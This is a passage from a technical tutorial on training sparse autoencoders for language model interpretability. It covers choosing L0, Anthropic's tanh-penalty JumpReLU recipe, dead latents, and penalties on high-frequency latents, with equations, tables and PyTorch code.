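If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike and $c_{dec}$ rises. In the 50-feature model, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0. It never reaches zero in a real SAE, because there are more latents than dimensions. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors, it is about 0.017. Computing every pair at once for 131,072 latents would need 69 GB of memory in 32-bit precision, but a random sample of 10,000 latents already gives 50 million pairs.

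Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and compared $c_{dec}$ with sparse probing on more than 100 tasks. Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can detect a known concept from just a few latents. In both models, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply at low L0, and probing was best just before that rise, at an L0 of around 200. They estimated the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at about 200 to 250. Most of the open SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100. Gemma Scope 2's targets, which range from 10 to 150, are also below 200, although those SAEs are for different models.

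### JumpReLU and BatchTopK at high L0

They also trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12. At low L0, both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had high $c_{dec}$ and poor probing performance. BatchTopK's $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 200 and then climbed, while JumpReLU's was lowest around 250 to 300 and climbed much less. JumpReLU also kept much more of its probing performance at high L0.

Their proposed explanation is that a trained BatchTopK SAE has one threshold for all its latents, which can be too low for some and too high for others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750 showed signs of this. When they projected activations onto its decoder directions, most projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group had very large values. JumpReLU can set a different threshold for each latent, and its thresholds spread further apart as L0 rose. The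 single BatchTopK threshold was much higher than the average JumpReLU threshold and, unlike that average, fell as L0 rose.

This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic's training method, which produced these JumpReLU SAEs, also differs in its sparsity penalty and in how it trains the encoder, and either difference could have contributed.

Similarly, in the toy models, the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to the true value of 11 across a wide range of λ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to Anthropic's method, but the plain L0 penalty could have the same effect wherever a gap separates false activations from true ones, because a threshold in such a gap gets no gradient. Whether this helps in a language model depends on whether its features leave such gaps.

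### How far to trust this advice

The warning against a very low L0 is well supported, but the figure of 200 is much less certain. The toy experiments show the mechanism directly, the proof covers a simplified case, and probing gets worse at low L0 in two language models.

The correct L0 depends on the SAE's width. For an SAE with only 25 latents trained on the 50-feature toy model, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because that is how many of the 25 most common features occur at once. Similarly, the benchmark with 16,384 features has a true L0 of 34, but an L0 of 25 worked well for SAEs with 4,096 latents. A value measured with 32,768 latents on one layer may therefore be wrong for a million latents or for another layer.

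The measure is also imprecise. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{dec}$ was nearly flat over a wide range, and its lowest point wasn't where probing peaked. Based on its language model results, the paper therefore looks for the bend just before the sharp rise, although the minimum was enough in toy models. It recommends $c_{dec}$ mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. Adjusting L0 automatically during training by following $c_{dec}$ worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a forum post on the same problem, claims that the true L0 is the only valid one, which is a more exact claim than the language model evidence supports.

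Probing is also only one use of an SAE. In the synthetic benchmark, latents at a higher L0 missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired falsely more often, so the best L0 depends on which error matters more. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) found a similar tradeoff when using SAEs to correct causal estimates. Sparser SAEs generally gave smaller errors, but less sparse ones gave more reliable confidence intervals. Reading every active latent on a token takes four times as much work at an L0 of 200 as at 50.

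Raising L0 seems to do little harm to the interpretability of individual latents. McDougall and colleagues found that higher L0s improved fidelity on Gemma 3 1B with little effect on automated interpretability scores. JumpReLU also behaves better at high L0, so an L0 that is too high is safer than one that is too low. For an SAE with about 32,000 latents on a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, a reasonable approach is to train at L0s of 50, 100, 200 and 400, discard any below the sharp rise in $c_{dec}$, and choose among the rest by testing them on the intended task.

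## Anthropic's variant, in which the sparsity penalty also trains the encoder

The plain L0 penalty and its squared version train only the thresholds, while the encoder learns from reconstruction error alone. In January 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published a method in which the sparsity penalty trains both. It keeps the JumpReLU function but replaces the count of active latents with a smooth function of their activations.

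### The loss and the settings

In the notation used so far, with $\theta_i = e^{t_i}$ for a trainable log threshold $t_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,f_i\lVert d_i\rVert_2\big) + \lambda_P\sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

The hyperbolic tangent rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the middle term is roughly a count of active latents. The last term, which the team calls the pre-act loss, is a small penalty on latents that don't fire. Decoder directions can have any length, so both penalties include that length to prevent training from lowering them just by rescaling activations and decoder directions.

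| Setting | Anthropic's value |
| --- | --- |
| Input scale | average length $\sqrt n$ |
| $c$, bandwidth ε, $\lambda_P$ | 4, 2, 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| $\lambda_S$ | about 10 to 20, rising linearly from 0 over the whole run |
| Decoder weights at the start | uniform between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Encoder weights at the start | transpose of the decoder, times $n/M$ |
| Encoder bias at the start | set so that each latent fires on a share $10{,}000/M$ of inputs |
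| Starting $t$ | 0.1 |
| Optimiser | Adam, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, gradient norm clipped to 1 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 over the last 20% of training |
| Batch | 32,768 |

$\lambda_S$ is still rising when the learning rate falls to zero, so the final L0 depends on the length and timing of the run as well as the final $\lambda_S$. A pilot run and a full run with the same $\lambda_S$ can therefore end at different L0s.

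After training, the team rescales every decoder direction to length 1 and adjusts the encoder to match. Each threshold must also be multiplied by the old length of its decoder direction, but the published list of changes omits this step. Without it, a latent whose decoder direction had length 0.5 would have a threshold twice as high as it should be, relative to its pre-activations.

### What a smooth penalty does to the encoder

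The table compares the three penalties for one active latent with $c = 4$. The L1 penalty is scaled to have the same slope as tanh at zero. The slopes show how strongly each penalty pushes the activation down, and so how much sparsity pressure reaches the encoder.

| Activation × decoder length | L0 | tanh | L1 | Slope of L0 | Slope of tanh | Slope of L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
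| 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 2 | 0 | 0.28 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 4 | 0 | 0.005 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 20 | 0 | practically 0 | 4 |

For weak activations, the tanh penalty behaves like L1. It lowers the encoder bias and turns the encoder direction away from inputs that activate the latent only slightly. For strong activations, the penalty is the same as under L0, so it doesn't train the encoder to make them smaller.

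Anthropic's description of the gradients is ambiguous. Anthropic writes that gradients flow through the straight-through estimator to all parameters, which suggests a second pseudo-derivative, with respect to the pre-activation $z$. Raising $z$ carries it across the threshold just as lowering $\theta$ does, so the derivative of the activation with respect to $z$ would need an extra term, $\theta/\varepsilon$, inside the window. The printed derivative lacks this term and is 1 for an active latent and 0 for a silent one, as in DeepMind's code. If the extra term is used, the bandwidth also determines which tokens train the encoder. If it isn't, the bandwidth matters only for the thresholds, and the encoder's sparsity signal comes entirely from the ordinary slope of tanh. *Sparse but Wrong*, which follows the recipe, gives a pseudo-derivative for the threshold only.

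### When shrinkage could return

Suppose a latent with decoder length 1 should have activation $g$. Minimising $(f-g)^2 + \lambda_S\tanh(4f)$ gives

$$f = g - 2\lambda_S\,\text{sech}^2(4f)$$

where $\text{sech}^2$ is the derivative of tanh. With $\lambda_S = 20$, an activation of 5 loses practically nothing. An activation of 0.5 would lose far more than its own size, but under this penalty an isolated activation is worth keeping only above $\sqrt{20}\approx 4.5$ anyway. At the recommended settings, then, the activations that survive are far beyond the range where tanh shrinks them.

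That depends on the input scale. An activation of 6 on inputs of length 60 becomes 0.1 if someone rescales the inputs to length 1. If they convert $\lambda_S$ to match but leave $c$ at 4, that activation falls on the steep part of the curve and loses about 10% of its value. To avoid this, they have to increase $c$ by the same factor that the inputs shrink, here from 4 to 240. Shrinkage could also return on Anthropic's own scale if $\lambda_S$ were well below 1, because activations of a few tenths would then be worth keeping.

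Anthropic had tried a tanh penalty in February 2024, on SAEs without a learned threshold. At the same L0, those SAEs recovered more of the language model's loss than SAEs with an L1 penalty, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, couldn't fix it by varying the penalty or the architecture, and put the idea aside. Anthropic uses tanh again in its 2025 recipe but doesn't say whether the JumpReLU function solved that problem.

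### The push on the thresholds

The tanh penalty reaches the thresholds through the pseudo-derivative of the JumpReLU, but the printed formulas overestimate how much the penalty jumps when a latent with a threshold above about 0.5 switches on. The true jump is from 0 to nearly 1. Backpropagation estimates it by multiplying the jump in the activation, $\theta$, by the slope of tanh at the latent's current activation. For an inactive latent the slope is 4, so the estimate is $4\theta$. Just above the threshold, the slope and the estimate are both close to zero. Averaged over the two halves of the window, the estimate is about $2\theta$ instead of nearly 1. The reconstruction error doesn't have this problem because it is quadratic, and for a quadratic function the average of the slopes at the two ends gives the jump exactly.

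At a threshold of 4.5, the penalty therefore pushes the threshold up nine times too hard. The isolated latent's threshold would settle at $2\lambda_S$ instead of $\sqrt{\lambda_S}$, or 20 instead of 3.2 for $\lambda_S = 10$. An input vector has a length of only about 60 in a model with $n = 3{,}584$, so in practice something else presumably stops the thresholds first, such as a gap between false and true activations. Either way, $\lambda_S$ isn't simply the penalty for one active latent, as λ is in the L0 loss.

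### The pre-act loss

A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, and it gets none from the tanh penalty unless its pre-activations reach the window. The pre-act loss gives such a latent a gradient on every token. Anthropic found this loss "extremely helpful" against dead latents.

The printed formula uses the activation $f_i$, which is zero for every inactive latent, however far its pre-activation is below the threshold. Implemented as printed, the loss would lower the threshold but would not change the encoder. *Sparse but Wrong* replaces $f_i$ with the pre-activation $z_i$, which fits the loss's name better and makes the loss both lower the threshold and raise the pre-activation. That paper describes the loss as acting on dead latents, although its formula, like Anthropic's, sums over all latents.

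The coefficient can be tiny because latents are inactive on most tokens. For a latent that fires on one token in 10,000, a pull of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on each inactive token adds up to 0.03 per activation. That hardly matters next to the reconstruction gradient, which is 2 when the activation is off by 1. For a latent that fires on one token in ten million, the pull adds up to 30 and dominates. Adam compensates for the gradient's small size. A dead latent has almost no other gradient, so its bias rises by roughly the learning rate on each step, or by 1 in about 5,000 steps.

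### The first few hundred steps

The initialisation makes the start of training very different from DeepMind's. Consider an SAE with 131,072 latents, whose inputs have 3,584 entries and point in random directions. The encoder weights start so small that each latent's pre-activations have a standard deviation of only 0.016. The bias places their mean 0.023 below the threshold, so each latent fires on 7.6% of inputs. The window extends 1 to either side of the threshold, so every token in the batch falls inside it for every latent, compared with about 98 tokens out of 4,096 in DeepMind's setup.

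The sparsity penalty can also reduce L0 by lowering the encoder biases, which is faster than raising the thresholds. Adam can lower a bias by 0.0002 per step, so once the penalty outweighs the reconstruction error, the bias can fall by one standard deviation in about 80 steps. If nothing else changed, lowering the biases this much would cut L0 from 10,000 to about 1,000. In DeepMind's method, the penalty doesn't affect the biases, and the thresholds need tens of thousands of steps to produce a comparable drop in L0.

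The same arithmetic favours reading 0.1 as the starting threshold rather than its logarithm, which is how Decode Research implements it. The bias places pre-activations close to the threshold, so nearly every active latent starts with an activation of about $\theta$. If $\theta = 0.1$, the 10,000 active latents add up to a reconstruction about a third as long as the input, with an FVU of roughly 0.5. If $\theta = e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$, the reconstruction is more than three times as long as the input and the FVU is nearly 7. The lower threshold also gives the encoder a stronger sparsity signal. Decoder directions start with a length of about 0.58, so tanh has 94% of its maximum slope at the lower threshold and 2% at the higher one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because DeepMind's runs recover from a much worse start.

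### Chanin's results

Anthropic published no benchmarks, sample code or theoretical argument with the recipe, and David Chanin thinks this is why few people used it. He tried it in 2025 because he needed JumpReLU SAEs to compare with BatchTopK for *Sparse but Wrong*. DeepMind's original method had been too slow for him on language models and had failed in toy models.

In *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, he reports that both problems went away with Anthropic's method. Training felt like using an L1 penalty, in that L0 changed when he changed the coefficient. He trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for 1 billion tokens, which in his experience is about when the original method only begins to respond. The method also worked in toy models, including the one where L0 stayed near its true value, though he says L1 SAEs do this far more consistently.

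The lopsided push on the thresholds may help keep L0 near its true value. Suppose a latent's false activations end at some value and its true ones begin higher up. Under either penalty, the false activations push the threshold up until it is $\varepsilon/2$ above them. With an L0 penalty, any true activations in the upper half of the window keep pushing it higher. With tanh, true activations above about 1 hardly push it at all, so the threshold can settle in a gap half as wide, provided the reconstruction is accurate.

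Chanin gives stronger evidence that the variant is convenient than that it produces better autoencoders. Neither the post nor the paper includes a run of the original method under the same conditions, so his comparison of the variant with the original relies on his memory of earlier runs. The language model comparison is with BatchTopK, on one layer of one model. He also adopted the whole recipe, so the results don't show which part of it solved the problems.

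Chanin's later work with Garriga-Alonso suggests that the encoder's gradients matter less. They got good results on synthetic data using DeepMind's procedure with a window about as wide, relative to the inputs, as Anthropic's. A JumpReLU SAE can therefore train well on such data even when the sparsity penalty doesn't train the encoder. The wider window may not fully explain these results, because they also started the latents at a norm of 0.5 and used no warm-up for λ.

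### DeepMind's contrary findings

The DeepMind team had already tried using pseudo-derivatives to train the other parameters too, and found that this worked less well than training only the threshold. In the same discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the team reported that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 gave worse trade-offs between fidelity and sparsity. The team member who replied gave no figures and couldn't remember whether the L1 version was slightly better or slightly worse than a gated SAE.

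Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that leaving the encoder without a sparsity gradient was "not necessarily a problem". Anthropic's recipe appears to contradict this directly, though the two teams may not have tested the same thing.

The L1 result is weak evidence about tanh, because L1 keeps penalising an activation however strong it is, whereas tanh at Anthropic's settings is flat over nearly the whole range of useful activations. The pseudo-derivative result may not apply either. If Anthropic's printed formulas are complete, its encoder receives only the ordinary derivative of a smooth penalty and never a pseudo-derivative.

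If Anthropic does use the extra term, the bandwidth could explain the disagreement. With DeepMind's ε of 0.001 and a λ of 6 × 10⁻⁴, a token in the window would send the encoder a gradient of $\lambda/\varepsilon = 0.6$ from the penalty alone. By comparison, an error of 0.0245 along the decoder direction, as large as the isolated latent's threshold, gives a reconstruction gradient of 0.05. Most batches would have no token in the window, so the encoder would get large gradients from the penalty, but rarely. A threshold is a single number and can average them out over thousands of steps, but each one would also disturb the thousands of encoder weights that determine what the latent detects. With a window 33 times wider, these gradients would be 33 times smaller and 33 times more frequent. In its answer, DeepMind doesn't say whether it tried the extra pseudo-derivatives with a wider window.

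DeepMind and Chanin also judged success differently. DeepMind compared fidelity at a given L0, and its published SAEs trained for 8 billion tokens, long enough for slowly changing thresholds to converge. Chanin mostly wanted SAEs that trained at all in a much shorter run. Training the encoder with the sparsity penalty could speed up early training and still leave the final SAE no better, or slightly worse.

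Anthropic's team wrote in the January post that it hadn't "extensively ablated all the decisions", and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Two months later, in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used JumpReLU with the tanh penalty to train cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers instead of rebuilding their own input. The largest, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million latents. The researchers found that the combination "modestly" outperformed alternatives on reconstruction error at a given L0, and suspected that other activation functions and penalties could work just as well. DeepMind didn't adopt the recipe for Gemma Scope 2, later in 2025, for which McDougall and colleagues kept the narrow bandwidth and a penalty based on L0.

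### Isolating the encoder's share

A direct test takes one changed line. This loss follows Anthropic's formulas, with the pre-activation in the pre-act loss, and reuses the `JumpReLU` function from the earlier code with `eps = 2`:

```python
def loss(x, lam_s, lam_p=3e-6, c=4.0):
    theta = log_theta.exp()
    z = x @ W_enc.T + b_enc
    f = JumpReLU.apply(z, theta)
    length = W_dec.norm(dim=0)
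    error = ((x - f @ W_dec.T - b_dec) ** 2).sum(-1)
    sparsity = torch.tanh(c * f * length).sum(-1)
    pre_act = (torch.relu(theta - z) * length).sum(-1)
    return (error + lam_s * sparsity + lam_p * pre_act).mean()
```

The earlier `window` function ignores negative pre-activations, but Anthropic's formula includes them. Deleting `& (z > 0)` makes the function match the formula. Anthropic also prints the derivative with respect to $t$ as $-\theta/\varepsilon$, whereas differentiating through `exp` gives $-\theta^2/\varepsilon$. Adam largely cancels the extra factor of $\theta$, because it divides each parameter's gradient by the gradient's recent size.

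Replacing `f` in the `sparsity` line with `JumpReLU.apply(z.detach(), theta)` stops the tanh penalty from training the encoder and changes nothing else. For the same weights, the thresholds receive exactly the same gradient as before. If L0 still responds quickly to $\lambda_S$ and the SAE is as good at the same L0, then the wide window, the initialisation or the pre-act loss makes Anthropic's version easy to train. If L0 stalls as it does in DeepMind's recipe, the cause is the encoder's gradient. The comparison needs a long run as well as a short one, because an advantage in the first billion tokens could disappear by the eighth billion.

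## Latents that fire too often or never

Two SAEs can have the same average L0 but very different firing patterns. In one, most latents may fire occasionally. In the other, a few dozen may fire on a third of all tokens while thousands never fire. A histogram of firing frequencies shows both problems.

### Reading the histogram

A latent's firing frequency $\omega_i$ is the share of tokens on which it fires. The frequencies across all latents add up to the average L0, so comparing the two is a quick check on the counting code. With an average L0 of 70, fewer than 700 latents can fire on more than 10% of tokens, because 700 frequencies of 10% already add up to 70.

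Both axes should be logarithmic. Frequencies span six or seven orders of magnitude, and a few dozen high-frequency latents would be invisible on a linear count axis beside bars of several thousand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a small separate bump of high-frequency latents on plots of this kind for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs with an L0 of about 70. Instead of this bump, Gated SAEs had a shoulder between 1% and 10% that the other two lacked.

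Dead latents are easy to miss on this histogram. Zero has no logarithm, so the plot leaves out any latent that never fired, and readers can notice the gap only by comparing the histogram's total with the number of latents in the autoencoder. Printing the number of dead latents next to the plot is safer.

The histogram is of little use until L0 has levelled off. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that this can take more than a billion tokens.

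### What DeepMind measured in 2024

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured how often latents fire in JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, though the number fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many of these latents as TopK SAEs, or fewer. With a cutoff of 1%, gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at high L0.

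Even in the worst case, fewer than 0.06% of latents, or at most 78, fired on more than 10% of tokens. In SAEs with an L0 below 100, 78 latents this frequent would make up at least 8 of the latents active on an average token. Someone reading the active latents on a token would see them constantly, and they tended to be harder to interpret than the rest.

Dead latents were rare in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and neither kind needed latents re-initialised during training. Of the two, only the TopK SAEs used an extra loss term to prevent dead latents. Gated SAEs trained with their original loss had about 40% dead latents at layer 20, even though the team periodically re-initialised them. A newer loss for Gated SAEs solved that problem.

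### Finding out why latents are dead

DeepMind's recipe normally leaves few dead latents, so having many suggests a mistake in the setup. The most likely causes are a starting threshold that is too high for the input scale and a λ warm-up that is too short.

A dead latent's largest pre-activation over a few million tokens indicates whether the latent can recover. If that value lies within $\varepsilon/2$ below the threshold $\theta$, the threshold still gets an occasional gradient and can come down. If the value is lower, the latent's encoder, decoder and threshold all get zero gradient, and only a change in the decoder bias, which shifts every latent's pre-activations, could revive it.

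If a dead latent still has positive pre-activations, the simplest repair is to lower its threshold to about the 99.9th percentile of its pre-activations over all tokens. The latent then fires on about one token in a thousand and starts to learn again. If that percentile is negative, the latent's encoder weights also need re-initialising. Anthropic's pre-act loss avoids the problem by giving inactive latents a small gradient throughout training.

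A latent that fires less often than the usual limit can still be useful. One that fires once in ten million tokens fires 800 times in a run of 8 billion, and may represent something rare.

### Why an L0 penalty allows high-frequency latents

Averaged over a batch, the L0 penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat\omega_i = \lambda M\,\bar\omega$$

where $\hat\omega_i$ is latent $i$'s frequency in the batch and $\bar\omega$ is the mean of these frequencies. The penalty depends on the mean and ignores the spread. Two latents that fire on 1% and 39% of tokens cost $0.40\lambda$ together, exactly as much as two that each fire on 20%. If the uneven pair reconstructs slightly better, training will prefer it. TopK has the same blind spot, since $k$ fixes only the sum of the frequencies.

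The threshold's final value also doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs. An isolated latent keeps every activation above $\sqrt\lambda$, whether its feature occurs on half of all tokens or on one in a million.

Gated SAEs may have fewer high-frequency latents because they use an L1 penalty, which increases with activation strength. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a member of the DeepMind team guessed that training JumpReLU SAEs with L1 would remove these latents, but the team hadn't checked. Anthropic's early tanh SAEs also had this problem, which fits the explanation because a tanh penalty is close to a count of active latents.

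### A penalty on frequency

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a penalty that does depend on the spread:

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat\omega_i\left(1+\frac{\hat\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second grows with the square of the frequency and exceeds the first once a latent fires more often than $\omega_0$. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the total penalty is now $1.92\lambda$ for the latents at 1% and 39%, and $1.20\lambda$ for the two at 20%.

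Differentiating with respect to $\hat\omega_i$ gives the price of one more firing, $\lambda(1+2\hat\omega_i/\omega_0)$. This takes the place of λ in the threshold's gradient.

| Firing frequency | L0 penalty | $\omega_0 = 0.1$ | $\omega_0 = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | λ | 1.01λ | 1.1λ |
| 1% | λ | 1.2λ | 3λ |
| 10% | λ | 3λ | 21λ |
| 39% | λ | 8.8λ | 79λ |

The change barely affects a typical latent, which fires 0.05% of the time. The linear term matters because, with the squared term alone, the penalty per firing would fall to zero for the rarest latents. Smith and colleagues note that frequencies would then cluster around the mean, with few rare latents as well as few frequent ones.

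The earlier code needs two new lines, and the loss becomes `error.mean() + sparsity`:

```python
freq = Step.apply(z, theta).mean(0)
sparsity = lam * (freq * (1 + freq / w0)).sum()
```

Each latent's firing frequency has to be averaged over the whole batch. If each device computes frequencies from only 64 tokens, sampling noise inflates the squared term, and with $\omega_0 = 0.01$ the penalty on a rare latent is about 2.6 times its intended size. With 4,096 tokens, the penalty is about 2% too large.

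Smith and colleagues tested values of 0.1 and 0.01 for $\omega_0$. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents from scratch on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using instruction-tuning data, and compared them with standard JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs. The penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents, while the rest of the histogram barely changed, particularly with $\omega_0 = 0.1$.

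Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard penalty, but still compared favourably with TopK and gated SAEs. The 2024 paper had suggested that gated SAEs might already be close to the best possible fidelity without high-frequency latents. If so, removing those latents would have eliminated most of a JumpReLU SAE's lead over gated SAEs, but this did not happen on the one layer tested.

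### Weighting interpretability by frequency

Measuring whether the penalty makes an SAE easier to interpret depends on how one averages over latents. The usual method gives every latent the same weight:

$$\text{uniform} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{frequency-weighted} = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i s_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is a latent's interpretability score. A language model writes an explanation of the latent from example texts, then uses the explanation to predict how strongly the latent fires on other texts. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and true activations.

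Suppose 75 of 131,072 latents fire on 20% of tokens each and score 0, while the others score 0.8, and L0 is 70. The uniform average is still 0.7995, but the frequency-weighted average is 0.63, because the 75 bad latents account for 15 of the 70 latents active on an average token. The weighted average is more useful to someone reading a token's active latents because it estimates how interpretable those latents are likely to be.

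Smith and colleagues give a more extreme case. An SAE could devote most of its latents to specific pairs of words and use the few left over to reconstruct everything else. It would score very well on a uniform average but badly on a weighted one.

The team's own uniform scores showed no clear pattern, with TopK and gated SAEs slightly ahead. For most SAEs, the weighted scores fell as L0 rose, but for SAEs with the new penalty they started to rise again at high L0, which the team couldn't explain. SAEs with the new penalty usually scored better than those with the standard one, although gated SAEs did best at low L0.

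### Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues kept a squared penalty on the distance from the target L0 and added a second penalty on high-frequency latents. With an aggressive version of the second penalty, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens in the residual-stream SAEs they examined, across model sizes and depths. They measured this on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They describe the second penalty without giving its formula or coefficient.

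A fixed L0 target changes the effect of such a penalty. If the penalty removes 75 latents that each fire on 20% of tokens, the average token has 15 fewer active latents, and training toward the target makes other latents fire more often.

Even without these latents, the remaining latents in Gemma 3 1B that fired more often were slightly less interpretable than the rarer ones. Interpretability seems to decline gradually with firing frequency, so 10% is a convenient cutoff rather than a natural boundary.

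### Are high-frequency latents a fault?

Smith and colleagues doubted whether their penalty was an improvement, and they had not tested it on practical tasks such as steering a model or detecting concepts. High-frequency latents might represent something meaningful that nobody had yet interpreted, or only some of them might be legitimate. The penalty might also just split each one into several rarer latents that are equally hard to interpret.

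Splitting a frequent latent into several rarer ones would reduce the penalty. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, one latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. Four latents that divide those tokens equally add a total of $0.8\lambda$, with the same L0 and reconstruction.

The penalty may even depend on some such sharing of work between latents. Suppose an isolated latent's feature is present on every token, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, and let $\lambda = 6\times10^{-4}$. Under the L0 penalty, the latent fires on 92% of tokens. Under the new penalty, its threshold settles where $\theta^2 = \lambda(1+2\omega/\omega_0)$, which gives a frequency of 69% for $\omega_0 = 0.1$ and 33% for $\omega_0 = 0.01$. Neither setting raises the threshold enough to bring the frequency below 10%. But the activations the latent drops leave a reconstruction error, which other latents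 can learn to reduce.

The frequency-weighted scores are some evidence against pure splitting. If one latent split into four that were just as hard to interpret, the weighted average would stay the same, but it usually rose. So if latents did split, the new latents must have scored better than the originals. That might be only because narrow latents are easier for a language model to describe than broad ones.

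A commenter on the post argued that high-frequency latents might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses on every token. Breaking them up would then take the SAE further from the model's real features even as its interpretability scores improved. The commenter also objected that the new term has no principled motivation, unlike the L0 penalty, which is motivated by finding a short description of each activation vector. The team agreed that something like this was plausible, but replied that ad hoc training methods often work well as long as the evaluation measures the right thing. The commenter accepted that but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure the right thing.

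*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) gives evidence that high-frequency latents come from the activations and are not an accident of training. Rajamanoharan, who had helped devise the penalty, was a co-author. The team trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its high-frequency latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no high-frequency latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, high-frequency latents appeared as before. The number of high-frequency latents also levelled off within about 100,000 steps, and further training didn't reduce it.

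Many latents that fire too often form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that takes both positive and negative values. If the quantity is usually far from zero, one of the two will fire on most tokens. Sun and colleagues found that most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner.

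They then sorted the high-frequency latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into types, each with a test that others can reuse.

| Type | What it tracks | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | The topic under discussion, which differs between texts | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the right way |
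| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight in the last ten singular directions of the unembedding matrix, which turns activations into token scores |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
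| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Some of these latents affect the model's output. Removing the direction of one nullspace pair made the model's predictions more confident. Much of that effect disappeared when the researchers froze the scaling factor of the final normalisation, which suggests that the model uses this direction to control its confidence. The evidence on context-binding latents is less conclusive. Steering with them made the model bring up the topic they had tracked in the same text, but the researchers couldn't rule out that these latents represent a general property that is hard to describe.

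The title claims more than the experiments show. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the high-frequency latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The retraining test can't distinguish these mixtures from real features, because removing a mixture's subspace would also make its latent disappear. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same subspace but different individual latents within it. A single high-frequency latent may therefore be an arbitrary direction in a real subspace, which would also make it hard to interpret.

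### Deciding what to do

The first step is to calculate the share of the L0 that comes from high-frequency latents, which is the sum of the firing frequencies above 10% divided by the sum of all firing frequencies. A share of 2% or 3% hardly justifies retraining, but 20%, as in the scoring example, matters to anyone who reads the active latents on a token.

The next step is to look for opposite pairs and run the tests in the table, starting with the position, alphabet and principal component tests, which need no steering. Latents that pass are worth labelling and keeping, but those that fail are not necessarily faulty, since there were many latents that Sun and colleagues couldn't explain.

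If these latents only clutter the display, researchers can hide them there and keep them in the reconstruction. This needs no retraining and doesn't reduce fidelity. Keeping them also matters for replacing activations inside the model or tracing how it computes an answer, since some carry signals that the model uses.

The frequency penalty makes most sense when an SAE is mainly meant for interpreting individual latents and high-frequency latents take up a large share of L0. A reasonable first setting is $\omega_0 = 0.1$, which disturbs the other latents least. An SAE trained without the penalty at the same L0 provides a baseline for comparing FVU, the frequency-weighted score and performance on the intended task.

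The penalty can also split a high-frequency latent into several that fire less often. To check for this, each high-frequency latent in the unpenalised SAE can be compared with the latents in the new SAE that point in a similar direction and fire on the same tokens. If the new latents' frequencies add up to roughly the old latent's frequency and their explanations are no clearer, the penalty has only split the old latent. In that case, or if the two SAEs do equally well on the task, the unpenalised SAE is the better choice, because it has one fewer setting to tune and doesn't assume that every real feature is rare.

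## How JumpReLU compares with TopK, BatchTopK and gated autoencoders

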